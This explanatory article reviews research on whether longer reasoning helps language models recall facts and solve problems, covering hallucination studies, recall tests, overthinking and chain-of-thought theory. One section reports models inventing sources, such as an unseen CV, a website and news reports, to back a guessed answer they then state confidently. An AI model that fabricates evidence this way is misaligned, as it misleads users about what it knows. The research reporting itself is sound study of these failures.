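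Thinking should help, because the model can write "Steven Spielberg" and then look up his year of birth. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models at different levels of thinking on 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question gives a description that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one question describes someone who could be Albert Einstein or the physicist Edward Witten, then says that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model had to choose between the two names. In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues asked it whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

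The table shows how the models did on these separate questions in the cases where they chose the wrong name.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Both facts right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 699 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 182 | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | none | 1,089 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | yes | 309 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
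| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 73 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 92 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 344 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 300 | 53% | 44% | 3% |

With little thinking, Claude had both facts right in 60.66% of its errors. No model had both facts wrong in more than 5.50% of its errors. Hu and colleagues treat getting both wrong as complete ignorance.

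That second figure probably makes ignorance look rarer than it is. The separate questions are yes-or-no questions, and the correct answers in each pair are one yes and one no. A model that knew nothing and said yes to both would get exactly one right. To get both wrong, it would have to say that Witten received the prize and Einstein didn't. So missing facts could cause many of the errors in the "one right" column.

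Lucky guesses probably explain little of the "both right" column. A model that guesses independently on the two questions is as likely to get both wrong as both right, however strongly it favors answering yes. Claude with little thinking made 424 errors with both facts right and only 9 with both wrong.

Two further tests support the view that the models often had the facts and failed to use them. When Hu and colleagues put profiles of both scientists in the prompt, Claude's 699 errors fell to 5, and six of the eight configurations made none. More thinking also helped some models. It cut Claude's errors on questions where it had both facts right when asked separately from 424 to 66, and its other errors only from 275 to 116. The two groups don't contain exactly the same questions before and after, because Claude also answered the separate questions again with more thinking. GPT-5.2 improved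 only slightly, and Gemini did a little worse.

The cause of these errors is less clear. Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations from the training data crowd out the decisive fact. But the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous, so they weren't simply choosing the better-known one.

Models can also fail to use facts that are in the prompt. Hu and colleagues report that, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Four models had error rates from 3.6% to 36.4% on 500 similar everyday questions. Supplying a fact could not fix these errors, because the questions already contained what the models needed.

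### Mixed and borderline cases

A fact that is absent from the training data doesn't count as missing here if the model could work it out from what it has learned. Perhaps nobody had written down that 572 is less than 120,523 before Kalai and Vempala used it as an example of a fact that follows from rules. A model that gets this comparison wrong has failed to compute. The same is true of the schoolteacher's birthday if the model could infer it from the twin's. An experimenter could discover this by asking about the twin, but would have to think of doing so.

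Deduction also complicates the test for stored facts, because a model might complete a Wikipedia passage correctly by working out the answer from other things it knows. Calderon and colleagues therefore turn thinking off when they test whether a fact is in the weights. If a model fails to reproduce a fact in that test but gets it right when it thinks, they classify the fact as "inference without encoding". They note that this category includes deductions, educated guesses, and some stored facts that their test missed.

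Right answers can also hide failures. In the scientist test, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat didn't have both facts right for 38% of its correct choices. Some of these must have been lucky guesses, since it had only two names to choose from.

Repeated sampling gives some protection against lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. A model guessing a birthday would almost never pass, but on a yes-or-no question, random guessing would pass 36% of the time. Always guessing yes is a bigger problem, because the model would score eight out of eight whenever the answer was yes. It is safer to ask questions with many possible answers and to vary the wording.

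A model can also fail for several reasons at once. To say on what day of the week the schoolteacher was born, it has to recall the date and then do some calendar arithmetic. If it lacks the date and is also bad at the arithmetic, neither thinking longer nor looking up the date will help on its own. An experimenter who tried each remedy separately would wrongly conclude that both were useless.

A tester can check the parts separately by asking for the date and then, in a new conversation, supplying the date and asking for the weekday. If the model passes both tests but still gets the original question wrong, it has failed to combine the steps. One correct weekday is weak evidence, because a guess is right one time in seven.

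### Unanswerable and unsolved questions

If a model fails at every budget we try, the question may be unanswerable, or it may need a larger budget. To show that it is unanswerable, we need a positive argument. The train question is unanswerable because it is consistent with both a trip of 80 kilometres, which would end at 1 pm, and one of 160 kilometres, which would end at 2 pm.

Sometimes a computer can prove that a problem has no solution. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which the player must combine given numbers to make 24. A program tried every combination, so any puzzle it couldn't solve was unsolvable. The researchers also built contradictions into competition mathematics problems. Being good at solving problems evidently doesn't guarantee noticing when one has no solution. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the ordinary problems but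 flagged only 21% of the contradictory ones as unsolvable. It did far better on the puzzles, flagging at least 90% of the unsolvable cases of each type.

A flawed problem and a problem that is too hard call for different replies. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level problems chosen by mathematicians, includes some flawed questions. To get credit for these, a model has to say that the question has no well-defined answer as written, or that it leaves something out. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics counts as wrong. If a problem is sound but too hard, the honest reply is that the model couldn't solve it. But in the experiments of *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (2026), models given tasks beyond their ability nearly always attempted an answer, even when the prompt encouraged them to admit ignorance.

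A hard open problem can look unanswerable for a long time. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Mathematicians failed to settle it for 167 years. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge found a proof while working with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

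So the question had a definite answer all along, and everyone who had tried to find it had run into a computation failure. A model asked in 2025 whether the hypothesis was true should have said that nobody knew. Saying that the question had no answer would have been wrong, and thinking for another 20,000 tokens would almost certainly have been a waste. A model trained before the proof appeared that still calls the problem open is missing a fact it could find with a web search.

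## Whether longer thinking helps a model recall facts

Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that models can produce many more facts when they think first than when they answer at once, even though recalling a single fact, such as the year a band formed, doesn't seem to involve any steps to work through. Zhao and colleagues found that asking models to think harder rarely gave more right answers and often gave more wrong ones. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a little thinking can help a lot even if further thinking doesn't.

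### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact, by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the bassist's name and either letting it continue or asking for the name. Four questions ask about the fact without the passage. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the article and ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

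Thirteen models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families answered each question eight times with thinking and eight times without. The grade for a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Replies that decline to answer or are only partly right don't count either way. The definitions are then:

- A model has **encoded** a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the passage, with thinking off.
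- A model **knows** a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four open questions that leave the passage out.

A model that knows a fact should be able to produce it in either direction, however the question is worded, so knowing a fact requires more than encoding it. Together, the definitions give five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
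| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking and 11 to 12% with thinking. Smaller models had encoded fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors as model size increased.

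The strict definition of knowing makes recall look worse than most users would find it, because a model must answer questions in both directions to count as knowing a fact. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions correctly for 74%.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known without it, but only 5 to 20% of those that were not encoded. We should expect this if thinking can retrieve a fact from the weights but can't supply one they lack. However, part of the difference may arise because the encoded facts were already closer to being counted as known. A model that can complete the Wikipedia passage may have failed only one of the four open questions, so a slight improvement would be enough for it to pass, whereas a model that can't complete the passage probably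 failed all four.

Thinking improved recall more for rare facts than for popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones. The rare facts gained more because the model had been failing to recall more of them, even though thinking recovered a smaller share of those failures (about 55%, compared with about 73% for popular facts).

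For GPT-5, thinking added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, even without thinking. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one. Alternatively, the options may let a model work in the easier direction. If "Love and Money" is one of the choices, the model can recall that band's bassist and check whether the name matches the one in the question.

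### Why thinking helps

Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions that they got right in nearly all of the eight answers. More varied answers could make a model more likely to be right at least once by luck, but they wouldn't by themselves produce this increase. Three Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently. So the benefit may depend on training, though the Gemma models were also smaller.

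Gekhman and colleagues studied the question in more detail with three models that can run with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Since the weights are the same in both modes, any difference comes from how the model uses them. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered each question up to 100 times in each mode.

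The measure was pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model names the right year in 3 of 100 answers, its pass@1 is 3% and its pass@10 is about 27%. A high pass@1 shows that the model usually gives the right answer, while a high pass@100 shows only that it is likely to do so at least once in 100 attempts. If thinking merely made a model favour answers it was already fairly likely to give, the advantage of thinking should shrink as *k* grows.

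Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with more attempts. In some cases pass@*k* nearly doubled. Part of the gain could come from wider guessing, since a model that tries many different years will sometimes hit the right one. This explanation is less plausible on EntityQuestions, where Gekhman and colleagues chose four kinds of question with too many possible answers for guessing to work well.

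The gains also did not seem to come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the gains were not noticeably larger on the more complex ones, although there were too few of those for a precise comparison.

#### Extra computation

One explanation is that extra tokens help regardless of their content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer after replacing its thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode.

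The repeated phrase contains no information about the answer, but the model performs calculations at every token and can use the results when it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. In one example, the model had to say when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. Repeating the filler phrase many times also led to the right answer, but writing it once didn't.

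On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, but results then got steadily worse at roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

For a single attempt, filler seems to provide most of the benefit of real thinking, which scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. But Gekhman and colleagues also used a measure that gives more weight to large numbers of attempts, and no amount of filler matched real thinking on that measure. So the content of the thinking also matters, at least for reaching answers the model rarely gives.

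#### Related facts

The thinking on these questions contained lists of possible answers or related facts more often than chains of deductions, which were rare. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra.

To check whether the related facts themselves helped, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model named the tenth king when the prompt listed the first nine, but named the seventh when the prompt contained meaningless text of the same length instead.

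On both sets of questions, the facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length. Replacing the model's thinking with the list of facts worked as well as full thinking on EntityQuestions and used far fewer tokens. The researchers call this factual priming, by analogy with the way one idea can make related ideas easier for a person to recall.

The researchers' main version kept some mentions of the right answer that didn't identify it as the answer. A list of candidates that includes the right one obviously helps. But when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the remaining facts still helped clearly more than filler, so listing candidates doesn't explain the whole effect.

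Calderon and colleagues compare this kind of recall to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but can't produce it. They often find it by thinking about related things or about where they came across it. The multiple-choice results resemble the feeling of knowing, in which people expect to recognise an answer that they can't recall. Calderon and colleagues don't claim that language models work like human memory. The comparison also leaves out a difference that matters for deciding how long to think, because a person with a word on the tip of their tongue senses that it's worth trying for longer, while a model could recover more facts by thinking without any such sense.

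#### Invented facts

Related facts help less when they are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking, then compared attempts where every fact was correct with attempts that contained at least one false fact.

| Questions | Right answers when all facts were correct | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
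| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap could arise because models invent more facts on questions they are likely to get wrong anyway, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. A smaller gap remained. On questions where attempts with only correct facts did well, attempts with a false fact tended to do somewhat worse. A false fact is therefore a warning sign of a wrong answer. It may also be a cause, but this comparison can't establish that, because an attempt that starts badly for some other reason could produce both the false fact and the wrong answer.

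Choosing attempts with no false facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The check for false facts used web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly, so this isn't yet a practical way to answer without outside sources. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train models to favour correct facts while thinking.

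### When more thinking brings more wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models that can think, without giving them search or other tools. They used three sets of questions:

- **SimpleQA**, the original version of SimpleQA-Verified.
- **FACTS Parametric**, which reflects things that people want to know, such as the highest hockey stadium in India.
- **FRAMES**, which often requires several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

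Most of the models were told to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The exceptions were GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of questions when given that instruction. Each model's thinking was then increased using effort settings, token budgets or budget forcing.

Most models' accuracy did not consistently improve with longer thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which both gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smaller budget had often cut off their thinking.

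Longer thinking often made wrong answers more common. On SimpleQA they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95.0% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, and few replaced a right answer.

Grok-3 mini, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA when it thought longer, but in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer. Longer thinking affected how often the model answered much more than it affected what the model could recall.

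Using the extra computation for separate attempts reduced errors more reliably. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common reply. All five gave fewer wrong answers, again mostly because they abstained more, while accuracy barely improved for most of them. This may be because a model's guesses vary between attempts but its "I don't know" is always the same, so abstention can become the most common reply.

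#### How a guess can become a confident answer

One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, a society for AI researchers. The answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years between 2009 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and declined to answer.

With high effort, the model wrote that he had "maybe" received the award in 2005. It then suggested that his CV might list that year, and treated a list of Fellows on the society's website as confirmation, although it could see neither the CV nor the website. After returning to 2005 many times, it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. Its thinking also included the false claim that the society named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the right answer.

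Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The imagined CV and website came from the same weights as the original guess, so they added no evidence, but they did add text that agreed with the guess, and the model's later tokens depended on that text.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked about the size of a bail bond in 2006. With 256 thinking tokens, it declined to answer. With 512, a summary of its thinking included the claim that CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents all put the bond at $2 million. The model had no access to any of these sources, and the bond was $3,000.

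These examples show that invented support can accompany growing confidence, but not how often this happens. In a broader measurement by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 45.7% of the way through its thinking at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But its thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, so an answer that appeared after the same number of tokens would be at a much lower percentage. The shift therefore suggests that the model wrote more about its wrong answers after they appeared, but doesn't show that it settled on them sooner.

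### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is that Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues compared different amounts of thinking in their main experiments. But they also tested six models with thinking off. The table shows their results on SimpleQA with no thinking and with short thinking, which averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens. Selective accuracy can be calculated from the other two figures.

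| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

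GPT-5's improvement took an average of only 477 thinking tokens, and its accuracy on the same questions then stayed roughly level as its effort increased. So a modest amount of thinking seems to be enough for a model to recall most of the facts that thinking can help it recall, and more thinking gives it more chances to reason its way to a guess.

The two small Qwen models did not give more right answers with thinking than without it, possibly because they had stored few of these facts. Qwen3-32B did benefit in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, but it is larger and had up to 100 attempts. Thinking can make a right answer appear at least once in 100 attempts without making it the model's usual answer.

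Zhao and colleagues repeated their SimpleQA experiment on four models without telling them to decline when unsure, and more thinking still gave no consistent improvement in accuracy. The main change was that wrong answers were far more common at every level of thinking, exceeding 90% for Qwen3-8B. The instruction matters more for the rise in errors with longer thinking than for the lack of improvement in accuracy, because a model can only turn "I don't know" into a wrong answer if it was saying "I don't know" before.

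The scoring method matters for the same reason. WikiProfile's grading leaves out declined and partly right replies, so a model that declines a question seven times and answers it correctly once gets a perfect grade. Those replies made up less than 5% of the total, so leaving them out changed little. On SimpleQA, however, the models often declined a third or more of the questions. Accuracy alone would have missed the 25-point rise in gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers, because declined questions and wrong answers both score zero.

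The facts differed too. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages to get facts that models had probably stored. SimpleQA questions are harder for models to answer, and some of the facts may not be stored at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested the effect of obscurity more directly with 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from facts that almost every model can recall to details such as the research field of a scientist with few citations. Thinking helped most in the third and fourth tiers, and the benefit disappeared in the seventh. Models can already recall the best-known facts without thinking, and they have probably never stored many of the most obscure ones.

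### Results on newer models

Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, including several released in 2026. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 points, with effects ranging from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the second most obscure tier of facts, thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 16.5% to 46.4%, so it can help a model recall some very obscure facts. Li attributes the losses largely to models declining more questions when they think. The scoring gave no credit for declining, even when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, so a lower score need not mean worse recall.

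Another comparison, *DeclineCraft* (2026), found an average gain from thinking of only 1.1 points across 13 models when they had no documents to consult. It also tested models on questions whose premises they couldn't verify, where the right response was to say so. Across 3,404 matched questions, thinking led models to replace that response with a flat denial of the premise 372 times, and did the reverse only 51 times. This is another way thinking can make a model more definite without giving it more evidence.

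Results were more favourable on *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a test of 9,045 questions that ask for three to ten items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award in certain years. A model's score combines the share of its items that are correct with the share of the correct items that it lists. Thinking improved this score in every comparison, and it helped more with simple lists than with questions that also asked for details about each item. Thinking may help with lists because each item a model recalls can help it recall the next. But the scoring doesn't reward abstention, so these results can't show whether thinking made the models better at recognising what they didn't know.

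Giving nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer helped much more than thinking did. It raised their scores by between 34 and 65 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 34.6 to 84.7. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that thinking can't substitute for missing knowledge. That may be true, but the page would also have helped with facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall.

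## Whether longer thinking helps with problems that must be worked out

Longer thinking soon stops helping when a model is trying to recall a fact. It can keep helping for much longer when the model has to work out the answer, because each written step can give it a result it didn't have before. How long it keeps helping depends a lot on whether anything can check the answers.

### Why written steps add computing power

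Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a question lists a long series of swaps: first cup with fourth, second with third, and so on. You could find the ball by following it one swap at a time. A language model that answers immediately can't do this if the list is long enough. It processes the whole list in parallel, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 successive rounds of computation, however long the list is.

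Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose number of gates grows at most polynomially, and whose gates can test whether most of their inputs are 1. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and finite precision can solve only problems in TC0 unless it writes intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without those steps, transformers that store each number in a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits lack the majority test.

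If the model can write, it can note the ball's position after each swap and start the next pass from there. The benefit depends on how many steps it may write.

| Written steps, for a question of length *n* | What a model could solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Any task of keeping track of a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
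| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves the second row, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves the third. The 2023 paper adds that no model could do the same without written steps if TC0 differs from a class called NC1, as most theorists believe. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes the result in the last row, which is by Merrill and Sabharwal. For a question of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, so in theory a dozen words of thinking add little, while a few thousand tokens add a great deal.

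*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* also shows that with *T* written steps, a model can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations, which the cup question requires, and on repeatedly squaring a number. The gains were largest for models with few layers.

These theorems concern questions that grow without limit, so a real model may still handle every list of swaps it is likely to be given. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and reduce 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a number of layers growing like log *n* is enough for some problems that are probably outside TC0. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the model still has to copy its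 intermediate results correctly, perhaps thousands of times.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

A model can spend extra tokens on one longer chain of thought (sequential scaling) or on separate attempts at the same question (parallel scaling). Only a longer chain can build on its earlier results, but separate attempts can run at the same time, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

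If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success and 45 attempts give 90%. So if a checker can recognise a right answer, a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can nearly always succeed given enough attempts. A proof checker such as Lean can recognise right answers in mathematics, and a good set of tests can come close for a computer program.

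When few attempts succeed, the checker has to reject nearly all the wrong answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It would accept about 48 of the 950 wrong answers, so nearly half of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Making more attempts wouldn't change that proportion.

The formula also requires *p* to be the success rate on the question at hand, which can't be inferred from an average over many questions. A model that solves 5% of a set of problems at the first attempt might have a 5% chance on each of them, in which case 45 attempts would solve about 90% of the set. Or it might always solve the same 5% of the problems and never the others, in which case 45 attempts would solve no more problems than the first attempt did.

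Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. This can work even if most attempts are wrong. For example, a right answer that comes up 30% of the time will usually win if no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. But if the right answer comes up 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer comes up 20% of the time, 45 attempts will produce about two right answers and nine copies of the wrong one. More attempts will make the vote even more likely to pick the wrong answer. A vote over DeepSeek-V3's ten counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK would have failed, because all ten were wrong.

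Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared extending a single attempt at a problem with making several separate attempts. A model with 1.5 billion weights normally used 385 tokens on a problem from GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. When they kept it thinking for about 16,000 tokens by repeatedly adding "Wait", its accuracy dropped by 11.8 percentage points. When they divided the same number of tokens among separate attempts and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose by 10.1 points.

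Voting suited this test because the model already got 82% of the problems right in a single attempt. Voting would do much worse on a problem that no short attempt can solve. A thousand attempts at the ten-digit multiplication, each cut off after fifty tokens, would almost certainly all fail, but one attempt with 20,000 tokens might well succeed.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

With "Wait", accuracy on the same GSM-8K problems first rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length of thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues saw a rise and then a decline in all three of their models, which had up to 8 billion weights, and on two harder sets of mathematics problems. They call the decline overthinking.

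They explain both halves of the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line, with a bell-shaped distribution around some centre, and the score is highest at the right answer and falls off on either side in another bell shape. If *d* is the distance from the centre of the model's answers to the right answer, and *s* is the sum of the two variances, then

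expected score = exp(−*d*²/2*s*) / √(2π*s*)

A darts player who aims too far left with a very steady hand will land every dart in the same wrong place. A little unsteadiness puts some darts on the target, but too much scatters them over the wall. The formula peaks when *s* equals *d*². If the aim is right, *d* is zero and any extra spread lowers the score.

The model's answers varied more as it thought for longer. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM-8K as thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a harder set, accuracy rose by 1.5 points when entropy rose slightly, but fell to 78.3%, about 5 points below where it started, when entropy rose much more. They conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion, since the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

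This explanation is more convincing for the decline than for the gains. Answers to mathematics problems don't behave like darts, because 41 gets no credit when the answer is 42. Varying a wrong answer will rarely produce the right one, whereas a model that was right 82% of the time can lose many right answers if its answers vary more. A rise of 5 points therefore suggests that the model corrected some mistakes. The decline may also come partly from the method, because a model that has finished its work and keeps receiving the word "Wait" is in a situation that was probably absent from its training.

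*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in finer steps, using two models with 32 billion weights and 60 competition problems. It defines the marginal utility of thinking as the change in accuracy from 500 more tokens. For one of the models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy changed with the token budget as follows.

| Thinking tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
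|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

Most of the benefit came early, and the last 4,000 tokens made the results slightly worse. The best token budget also depended on the problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from 1 to 5, it was about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level and 7,500 at the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong as the budget grew. They report that changes to wrong became more common than changes to right beyond about 7,000 tokens, but this crossover is hard to trust because their figures are inconsistent. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 43 changes to right and 61 to wrong, which would have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose by about a point over that range.

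Their individual cases are more useful. They read 80 cases in which the model's answer changed from right to wrong, and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it decided it might have counted some cases twice and changed its answer to 198. In another 16 of the 80, the model tried a second valid method and made a mistake carrying it out.

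Zhou and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that adding "Wait" causes the decline. When the model chose by itself to think for a long time, its accuracy was 54.2% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and fell to 47.3% with 12,000 to 16,000. But a model naturally thinks longest about the problems it finds hardest, so we'd expect lower accuracy on those problems even if the extra thinking helped.

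Zhao and colleagues found that when a model overthinks questions about facts, most of the new errors replace an "I don't know". On these problems, however, the model often had the right answer in its notes and then dropped it. A system that could check answers would have kept 220.

### From adaptive networks to controllers

If easy problems need 1,000 tokens and hard ones 7,500, a single budget will be too small or too large for most problems. Researchers had been looking for ways to adjust the amount of computation to each problem since before language models could think in text.

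In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves let a network process each input several times before moving on to the next. After each round, the network produced a halting probability, and it stopped once these added up to nearly 1. If the first three were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it would stop after the third round and output an average of the three results, weighted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. During training, Graves penalized each extra round to discourage unnecessary computation. The method greatly improved results on tasks such as addition and sorting. On Wikipedia text the gains were small, but the network spent more rounds at points that were hard to predict, such as the spaces between words. However, the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

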